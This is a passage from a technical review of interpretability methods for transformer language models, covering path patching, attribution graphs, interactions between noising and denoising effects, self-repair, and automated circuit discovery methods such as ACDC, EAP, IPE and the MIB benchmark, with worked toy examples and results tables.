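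With more layers, the product has one factor per layer, and each path takes one term from each factor. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths: the direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 through a head in each layer. If the attention patterns stay the same, the output is additive in the path inputs, and the rules above all give the same result.

Heads compute their attention patterns from the same tokens, so the patterns can also change between prompts. Suppose a head's contribution is its attention weight times a value. On the clean prompt, the weight is 0.8 and the value is 5, so the head contributes 4. On the corrupted prompt, the weight is 0.2 and the value is 1, so it contributes 0.2. If we freeze the weight at 0.8, changing the value accounts for 0.8 × (5 − 1) = 3.2 of the 3.8-point difference between the prompts. If we freeze it at 0.2, changing the value accounts for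 only 0.8. Choosing where to freeze the weight is therefore a choice of whether to switch the weight or the value first. Path expansion divides up the value's part exactly but takes the weight as given.

Besides layer normalization, Elhage and colleagues leave out MLPs, which had proved much harder to understand than attention heads. They consider leaving out MLPs a major weakness of their analysis.

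### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) extends this kind of linear analysis to models with MLPs. It trains a "cross-layer transcoder" to approximate the MLPs with features, which are units intended to be easier to interpret than neurons. It substitutes the transcoder for the MLPs to make a replacement model, then traces the computation on a single prompt and draws it as an attribution graph. The paper applies this method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

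The graph holds attention patterns and normalization scales fixed at their values for the prompt, so the steps from one feature's output to a later feature's input involve only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the output logits and error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges and a constant. Multiplying along a longer route gives a feature's effect through that route, so the total linear influence of one node on another is a sum over paths.

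In the small network, we can apply this kind of freezing by writing f1 = s² as a weight s multiplied by a value s, and fixing the weight at 3, its value in the clean run. Then f1 = 3s, and the four paths contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. These contributions equal the Shapley values only because f1 is a square and the corrupted stream is zero. With a corrupted input of 0.5, the true change in f1 would be 9 − 2.25 = 6.75, but the frozen version would give 4.5.

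The frozen version can get the total right and still be wrong about the effect of a single intervention. It predicts that corrupting the path through f0 and then f1 will lower the output by 6. The output actually falls by 8, because the corruption also lowers the weight. An attribution graph describes how the parts of one run add up, but not what would happen if one of them changed.

Features also cause interactions, because a feature is active only if its input is large enough. Suppose a feature passes on its input if that input exceeds 1 and outputs 0 otherwise, and two paths supply 0.8 and 0.7. The graph correctly divides the output of 1.5 into 0.8 and 0.7, but removing either path turns the feature off and reduces the output from 1.5 to 0. Sums over longer routes therefore reliably predict the effect of a change only if it leaves the same features active.

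Researchers can test for such failures by intervening. The open-source package circuit-tracer, described on PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, computes attribution graphs and lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

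### What the frozen graph leaves out

An attribution graph's error nodes and frozen values make it match the original model's output on its prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is complete. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the start of any route that reaches the output through one is unexplained. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the paper, reports that the largest transcoder's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. This figure measures how well the features stand in for the MLPs, but not what is lost by freezing attention.

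Freezing attention causes no error on the original prompt, but it removes every route through a query or a key. For some behaviours, these routes are the main part of the mechanism. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. A graph with frozen attention could show the name movers copying "Mary", but not the effect of the S-inhibition heads on where the name movers attend.

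*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and adding the results to attribution graphs. Pairs are the natural unit because an attention score is the product of a query and a key. If two features contribute 2 and 1 to the query and two others contribute 3 and −1 to the key, the query is 3, the key is 2, and the score is 6. This score is the sum of four terms, 6, −2, 3 and −1, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. As in inclusion–exclusion, the division is exact because it keeps interactions as separate terms instead of assigning them to single paths.

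The division is exact only for the score. The head then converts its scores at all positions into weights that add up to 1, so the same score can produce different weights in different sentences. A feature pair that raises the score of every position by the same amount has no effect on the weights. Explaining why a head attends to one token therefore requires comparing that token's score with the scores of the other tokens.

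*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) approaches the same problem without a replacement model, which avoids the transcoder's errors. Its method, ACC++, looks for signals in small subspaces of the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another, and traces them back to the components that wrote them. It needs only one forward pass and no patching. The circuits explain the model's attention decisions on one prompt, but they do not divide the difference in output between two prompts among paths.

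## How far one component's effect depends on the others

The rules for dividing a total effect disagree only when paths interact, so the choice of rule matters in practice only if real models contain large interactions. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measure these interactions by comparing the noising and denoising effects of single components.

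### What makes an interaction large

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M a component. The interaction is

Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

which is the noising effect of M minus its denoising effect. For f0 in the small network from the first section, it is 10 − 6 = 4. The total effect of 12 then splits into the denoising effect of 6, the interaction of 4, and 2 for restoring everything that bypasses f0 while f0 stays corrupted.

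Both effects are path-specific, though the paper uses that label only for the denoising effect. The noising effect's reference state is the clean prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let Ψ(z) be the output as a function of the residual stream z at the point where M writes to it. Between the corrupted and the clean prompt, M's output changes by a vector δ_M, and the rest of the stream changes by δ_B. Noising measures how much Ψ changes when the stream moves by δ_M and the rest of it is clean. Denoising measures the same move when the rest is corrupted. The two differ if the slope of Ψ along δ_M changes as we move along δ_B, which is what a second derivative measures. If Ψ is smooth, the interaction equals

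δ_Mᵀ · H · δ_B,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The interaction therefore can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature of Ψ in that region.

In the small network, the stream after f0 is s, and the rest of the network computes s + s², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. Between the prompts, f0 changes by 2 and x changes by 1, so the interaction is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The interaction is zero for f1 because only a sum follows it.

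In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same along the way.

The interaction is zero if either M or the rest of the stream is the same under both prompts, or if the later layers add up the effects of the two changes. Models compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a hand-written program into transformer weights, usually meet the last condition. Of 129 such programs, 99 had interactions below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so two changes can interact only if some operation uses both, for example to compare two counts. Researchers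 use compiled models as benchmarks because the correct circuit is known, but success on them does not show that a method can handle interactions.

### Rankings that disagree

Ranking a language model's attention heads by their noising effects can give a very different order from ranking them by their denoising effects. The table gives the rank correlation between the two effects across all heads in a model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

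| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Singular exchanged with plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gender or profession word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | Start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Greater-than | Start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |
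| Indirect objects | Three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | Three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. Similar wording is not enough, since the greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of a year. The formula depends on the distance between activations and the curvature of the model, so the same task can give 0.513 in one model and 0.10 in another.

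A rank correlation over all heads also gives the many heads that barely affect a task as much weight as the few that matter, so a low correlation could come mostly from changes in the order of the unimportant heads. The results for single heads rule this out for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Those results are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, with three new names in each corrupted prompt.

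| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
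| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but noising it barely hurts performance because its interaction is −2.281. Noising head 9.6 even improves the model's answer on average. Ranking heads by noising alone would put head 9.6 near the bottom, although it writes the correct name to the output.

Denoising fails for the heads earlier in the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt repeats no name, so heads that detect repetition have none to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, because denoising inserts an output that the head computed on the clean prompt, where it did detect the repetition. The obstacle must be later in the circuit. If the clean prompt is about Mary and John, the corrupted prompt mentions neither, so the name movers can't copy "Mary" even if the earlier heads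 direct their attention correctly.

Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings are nearly the same, but all four induction heads rank outside the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which is second in the table. Both prompts repeat a name in the same positions, so heads that encode those positions probably have almost the same output in each.

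The denoising effect also varies widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Patching several components together

The joint effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus a correction for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these corrections cross-interactions. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, so nobody can use the heads' individual scores to predict the effect of noising a whole circuit.

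In the small network, f0 and f1 have a cross-interaction of −8, because each single score includes the 8 points from the path through both. A negative cross-interaction can therefore mean just that one component feeds the other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative cross-interactions, as we would expect from the order in which the circuit passes information.

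A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is removed. On the greater-than task, noising MLP 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and noising MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but noising both lowers it by 1.107. These figures use average activations instead of activations from a single corrupted prompt, but both methods show the same pattern.

Cross-interactions can be large enough that a bigger knockout does less damage than a smaller one. Noising the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The larger knockout did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Whether the 118 heads outside the circuit help or harm depends on the state of the circuit. They help when it is intact, since noising them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been noised, noising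 them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1, so they must have been pushing the model toward the wrong name.

### Self-repair

The low noising effects of the name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues noticed self-repair when they found the backup heads. They suspected that dropout caused it, since this training technique switches off random parts of a network and so favors having backups.

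McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is measured by changing the layer's output while holding every other component at its clean value, and the total effect by letting the change spread through the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one might expect it to be larger because breaking a layer should also break whatever depends on it.

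McGrath and colleagues saw two kinds of response. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. Some later MLPs, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less after the intervention. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The result shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in models that use it.

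Suppose an early component adds 1 to the output on the clean prompt and 0 when corrupted. A later component might add nothing unless the early one is corrupted, or it might subtract 70% of what the early one adds.

| Response | Clean output | Early component noised, later one recomputed | Early component noised, later one held at its clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
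| Less erasure | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 |

If we hold the later component fixed, we measure only the direct path, and the loss is 1 in both cases. If we recompute the later component, we also include the path through it. This path's opposing effect, called self-repair, is −1 in the first case and −0.7 in the second, so the loss falls to 0 and 0.3.

When GPT-2's name movers are noised, reduced erasure appears to matter at least as much as replacement by backup heads. In the intact model, noising negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25. Once the name movers have also been noised, noising 10.7 lowers it by 0.27. This change of about 1.5 is larger than the corresponding changes for the eight backup heads, which total 1.06 in the figures that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers contribute about the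 same amount whether or not the name movers are noised.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked beyond selected tasks by replacing the outputs of single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing a head's output lowers its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

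Part of this repair comes from layer normalization rather than from other components. When Rushing and Nanda froze everything after the head except layer normalization, some of the lost logit still came back. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, to which the head contributes 0.5, and the scale rises by 2% when the head is removed. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A logit difference of 3.5 with the same contribution from the head would fall by 0.44, because the 2% increase applies to a smaller number.

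Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values before averaging. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Researchers who report a direct effect should still state whether they froze the normalization scale.

It is still unclear why models repair themselves. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components and so has an effect similar to dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it also removes the signal that the job needs doing. In support, they report that the backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this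 kind. The change in normalization suggests that some repair may also be an accident of putting the model in a state that no prompt produces.

### Holding later components at their starting values

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues build the choice of frozen components into the measurement itself in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026). For a set of patched components M and a set of later components W, they define

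- noising effect with W held = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))
- denoising effect with W held = Y(a′, M(a), W(a′)) − Y(a′).

The run holds each component in W at its value on the starting prompt and recomputes everything else, so the effect includes only the paths from M to the output that don't pass through W. If W contains every later head outside M, the noising version is the same as Wang and colleagues' path patching with M as the sender and the logits as the receiver, because both recompute the MLPs.

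The components in W are the "witnesses" mentioned earlier, which are different from recanting witnesses. The replacement example above contains one of each. The later component is the witness because we hold it fixed. The early component is the recanting witness because the output receives its corrupted value while the later component behaves as if the early one were still clean.

Researchers rarely know in advance which components will compensate, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over randomly chosen sets M and W. When each group was noised alone, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With averaging, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, an order that fits the roles Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads. The backups' original 0.74 still suggests that they also contribute in the intact model, because a group that did nothing until the name movers failed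 should score about zero when noised alone.

The averages depend on how often we hold each component. In the example of replacement, noising the early component lowers the metric by 1 if we hold the later one and by 0 if we don't. Holding the later one in half of the draws gives an average of 0.5, and holding it in 90% gives 0.9. Like Shapley averaging, this is a reasonable way to rank components, but the average isn't the result of any single experiment, and these scores don't add up to the total effect.

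It is also possible to expose a backup without holding components fixed. If the early and the later component are both in M, noising them together also causes a drop of 1. This may explain why witnesses added little when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the measure to search for circuits. Holding all eligible witnesses made the circuits worse on all three of their criteria in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task but lowered their other two scores. The default settings for all three models hold no witnesses. However, the criteria let all unpatched components recompute, which may put a search that holds some of them fixed at a disadvantage.

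Which components to freeze depends on the question:

| Question | Patch | Later components |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model lose if this component fails? | The component, in a clean run | Recompute all |
| What does the component write directly to the output? | The component, in a clean run | Hold all, including the normalization scale |
| What would it lose if certain backups could not respond? | The component, in a clean run | Hold those backups and recompute the rest |
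| Does the model depend on any of several copies? | All the copies, in a clean run | Recompute the rest |
| What can the component restore by itself? | The component, in a corrupted run | Recompute all |

Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the first or fourth measurement, because the deployed model will recompute everything and its backups will respond. There is more reason to hold the backups fixed when studying how the intact model produces its answer, since their response to damage isn't part of that computation.

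The S-inhibition heads work mainly through the name movers, so holding every later head fixed would be a mistake when measuring their effects. Head 8.6 has the largest noising effect in the model, at 1.214 points, but most of that would disappear if the name movers couldn't respond. To study head 8.6 without self-repair, a researcher would have to let the name movers recompute and hold fixed only the heads that compensate for them. She therefore needs to know part of the circuit before choosing which heads to hold fixed.

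## Searching for the important paths

GPT-2 small has 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16, paths through its heads and MLPs, before we distinguish token positions or a head's query, key and value. Scoring one path takes little compute, because only the components on it have to run again, but scoring all of them at a million paths a second would take about 3,000 years. Most automated methods therefore score edges, since there are only tens of thousands of them. A few search for paths directly, examining only a small fraction.

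### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) in 2023. It starts with the full graph and works backward from the output, as Wang and colleagues did by hand. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC tests each edge by corrupting it together with all the edges already removed, then measuring how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge; otherwise, it restores it.

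With a threshold of 3 points, ACDC removes the edges x → Y and f0 → Y from the small network in the first section, because they contribute only 1 and 2. It keeps the other four edges, each of which changes the output by at least 5. The resulting circuit contains both paths through f1 and outputs 9 instead of 12. Small losses can add up because ACDC compares each removal only with the step before it.

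The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order of its tests. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. ACDC removes the first one it tests, since the other compensates, and then keeps the second, since nothing is left to compensate. The resulting circuit works, but it contains only the head tested second. A method that scores each edge separately in the intact network would give both heads' edges a score of zero, so its circuit would omit both heads and fail to produce the answer.

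### Estimating all the edges at once

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from gradients, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v, the estimated change in the metric L is

(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of L with respect to v's input).

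One forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients. Syed and colleagues average the size of this estimate over many prompt pairs and keep the highest-scoring edges.

The gradient gives only the slope at the clean prompt. A variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean state. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) distinguish a version that interpolates the model's input from one that interpolates activations inside the model. The table shows the results of applying EAP and the input version of EAP-IG to the small network.

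| Edge | Loss when patched | EAP estimate | EAP-IG estimate, interpolating the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f0 → Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| f1 → Y | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x → f1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| f0 → f1 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| x → f0 | 10 | 14 | 8 |

EAP overestimates the last three edges because the slope of s² falls as s moves from 3 toward 0. EAP-IG underestimates them, but its scores for the two edges into f1 add up to exactly 9. Interpolating the input changes x and f0 together, so each edge's score is its average effect as the rest of the network changes too. In this example, the two scores equal the Shapley values of the paths through f1. Interpolating only f0's output and leaving x clean gives an estimate of 8 for f0 → f1, which matches the effect of patching that edge, so the two versions of EAP-IG estimate different effects.

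Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. EAP did better than ACDC at recovering the circuits for indirect objects and greater-than. ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third task, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function.

EAP did well even though its estimates were often wrong. On the documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reasons that a circuit depends on the ranking of edges rather than on accurate magnitudes. The line that best predicted exact effects from EAP scores had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that EAP overestimates effects by a factor of two. The slope alone doesn't show this, because random errors in the estimates also flatten the line. With a correlation of 0.52,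 a slope of 0.531 means the EAP scores and the exact effects have almost the same spread. EAP did overestimate several of the largest effects.

EAP also fails if the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output. This divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics instead. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

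### What the linear estimate leaves out

Attribution patching can be applied to whole components as well as edges. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse its error for a component whose activation changes by δ:

true effect − estimate = ½ · δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. The same formula works for the edge f0 → f1. The second derivative of s² is 2 and the edge changes by −2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4. Adding it to the estimated change of −12 gives the correct value, −8.

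The correction is practical because two backward passes are enough to get the product of H and δ without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the correction by the size of the original estimate and correcting only components with a high ratio. For f0 → f1, the ratio is 4/12, so the estimate is off by a third of its own size. When the prompts differ too much for one correction, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

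Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of a single neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

Even perfect scores for single components would leave out their interactions, such as the 4 points between the two edges into f1. An interaction comes from a second derivative involving both edges, and calculating these for every pair would take a lot of compute. The omission affects how well the top components work together as a circuit, though Zhang and Wang point out that it doesn't affect a ranking of components patched one at a time.

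### Important edges without an important path

A path can be unimportant even if all its edges have high scores and those scores are exact. In the earlier graph, P and Q feed V, and V feeds R and S. Suppose V passes on one number from P and one from Q, R reads only P's number, S reads only Q's, and the output is the sum of R and S. Each number is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Every edge then has an effect of 1, but the path P → V → S has no effect because S does not use P's number.

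An edge can also have no total effect even though the individual paths through it do. Suppose A copies x, B outputs −A, and the output is A + B. The two paths from x have effects of 1 and −1, so corrupting the edge x → A changes nothing. EAP gives this edge a score of zero. ACDC keeps all the edges after A, since removing any one of them changes the output, but then removes x → A, the only edge that connects them to the input.

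### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for whole paths from the input embeddings to the logits. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, passes a change along one path while every other input stays clean:

1. Take the difference between the first component's corrupted and clean outputs.
2. Add this difference to the next component's clean input, run that component, and subtract its clean output.
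3. Pass the new difference to the next component and repeat until the end of the path.
4. Add the last difference to the final residual stream and compute the logits.

For the path x → f0 → f1 → Y in the small network, the input x changes by −1 and the output of f0 changes by −2. This lowers the input to f1 from 3 to 1, so f1's output changes by 1 − 9 = −8. The network's output falls from 12 to 4, as in the copied graph.

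The new part of IPE is its automated search for paths. Brunello and colleagues say IPE also differs from current path patching because earlier methods patch sets of paths that share edges. This is true of Wang and colleagues' procedure, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' general form can isolate a single path, and Brunello and colleagues themselves say that this approach aligns with their definition of a path's contribution.

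That search starts at the logits and extends partial paths backward. To score a partial path such as f1 → Y, it corrupts f1's entire output, so the score covers every route from the input to f1. If the score reaches a threshold, the search extends the path to each component that feeds f1. Otherwise it drops the path and all its extensions.

This saves work without missing important paths only if no extension can have a larger effect than the partial path. Brunello and colleagues assume this without proving it. It holds for f1 → Y, which scores 9, while its extensions through x and f0 score 5 and 8. More generally, it holds if corrupting any of a component's inputs always pushes the output in the same direction. It fails when inputs cancel. Suppose the output is C = A + B, where A = 5x and B = −5x. Corrupting C changes nothing, so the search stops there, although the path through A has an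 effect of 5. Brunello and colleagues also observe that longer paths tend to matter less, but that doesn't rule out such cases.

They considered searching forward from the embeddings, which would let them reuse the change already computed for the start of a path. But the effect of an unfinished path depends on everything after it, so scoring it exactly would require running the rest of the model. A gradient estimate of this effect worked badly in the early layers, where a wrong decision discards the most paths.

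The choice of score also affects which paths appear important. With corrupted prompts, Brunello and colleagues average the relative rise in the wrong answer's probability and the relative fall in the right answer's. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 in the wrong answer counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in the right one, so a path can score highly without much effect on the model's likely output.

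On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The node figure is less impressive than it sounds, because lowering the threshold adds components outside the circuit as well as those in it. The edge figure may be low partly because Wang and colleagues' search allowed a connection between two heads to run through MLPs. Lowering the threshold also exponentially increases the computation the search needs, and Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

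### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares circuits on common tasks and models. It keeps a circuit's edges clean, corrupts the rest, and measures

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)),

where m is the logit difference. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or scores from which the benchmark can build them. The benchmark then computes two areas from the curve of faithfulness against size:

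- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0.5. Circuits that outperform the full model, for example by leaving out negative name movers, get a better CPR but a worse CMD.

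Arad and colleagues and Brunello and colleagues report these scores, with CPR first and CMD second:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating the input | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
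| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, corrupting paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

The two scores in a cell aren't always for the same circuits. An average faithfulness of 2.24 means the average distance from 1 is at least 1.24, so IPE's CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 must come from a different selection of edges. Presumably one selection ranks edges by their signed scores and the other by the scores' absolute values.

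With corrupted prompts, IPE is among the best methods on GPT-2 small but only slightly better than random on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE finds too few edges in Qwen-2.5 because the model has many more layers and the search keeps returning to the same edges through different paths. A lower threshold might help, but the search would require much more computation.

The benchmark is also a poor test of a path-based method because it accepts only scores for components and edges, so Brunello and colleagues give each edge the sum of the scores of its paths. In the small network, f1 → Y would get 5 + 8 = 13, although patching it has an effect of only 9. Once the paths are converted to edges, the circuit also includes every other path those edges can form.

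On Qwen-2.5, exact edge patching does worse than the gradient estimates on most measures. This may be because the benchmark tests edges in groups, while exact patching tests each edge against a fully clean background. Input interpolation, by contrast, averages over backgrounds in which the other activations have changed too.

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in all three columns. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues built it in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* by averaging the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a method that learns which edges to keep. Another entry had especially strong CMD scores after dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data.

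### Paths that recur across examples

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, look for paths that recur whenever GPT-2 small uses a particular skill, such as induction. They first split each MLP's output:

MLP(x + h) = MLP(x) + MLP(h) + compensation,

where h is the attention output. For the small network's f1, this gives 9 = 1 + 4 + 4. The compensation is the interaction between x and f0. The split is exact, but the interaction gets its own term and belongs to neither path.

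They then use ACDC to find circuits for many examples and for two altered versions of each. For the induction example "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 continues with "question", one altered version removes the repetition and the other keeps only the last token. A path's score is the share of examples in which it appears in the original circuit but in neither altered one. The score measures how often a path recurs rather than how much it changes the output, so a path that is crucial in 10% of examples scores lower than one that barely exceeds ACDC's threshold in 70%.

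The model kept its original answer on none of the induction examples after the induction paths were removed, compared with 29% after 500 random paths were removed. But removing the paths for any of the tested skills had almost the same effect on the others. For example, the model kept its answer on only 1% of previous-token examples after losing the paths for an object-counting task. The test shows that the paths are important, but not that they are specific to one skill.

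Chen and colleagues also conclude that simpler skills sit in earlier layers and form part of more complex ones. They place the previous-token skill in layers 0 to 2, although their list of its main receivers includes two components in layer 11. As evidence for the second claim, they report that 74% of the edges for induction also belong to the previous-token skill, compared with 19% for ordinary ACDC circuits. By their definition, this measures how much of induction lies inside the previous-token skill, but the claim requires most of the previous-token skill to lie inside induction.

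It is also unclear which procedure produced the results. An earlier version, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), used a greedy search that set removed edges to zero and kept the model's top token unchanged. The 2026 version describes ACDC with corrupted activations and KL divergence. Yet both versions report the same accuracies after removing paths, and their path counts match for every skill.

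### Removing heads before the search

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, speed up Wang and colleagues' backward search by discarding heads in advance. Accelerated Path Patching has four steps:

1. Use FLAP, an existing pruning method, to rank heads by their weights and activations and remove the lowest.
2. Repeat this with a version that ranks heads by how much their activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts.
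3. Keep every head that either version kept.
4. Run automated path patching on those heads.

The first ranking can keep heads that matter but behave similarly on both prompts, and the second finds heads that respond to the change in the prompt. Using both removes 56% of heads on average. This reduces computation by even more, between 59.63% and 93.27%, because path patching tests pairs of senders and receivers. If 44% of heads remain in each role, about 19% of the pairs remain.

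Andersen and colleagues tested five tasks on four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The faster search produced somewhat smaller circuits than the full search, and they restored 70.42% of the logit difference on average, compared with 76.00% for the full search.

| Task and model | Full search: heads, performance | Faster search: heads, performance | Share of the full search's heads recovered |
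|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 21, 96.95% | 19, 82.47% | 85.71% |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 large | 193, 92.60% | 92, 68.33% | 47.66% |
| Gendered pronouns, GPT-2 large | 73, 73.94% | 23, 79.65% | 34.24% |

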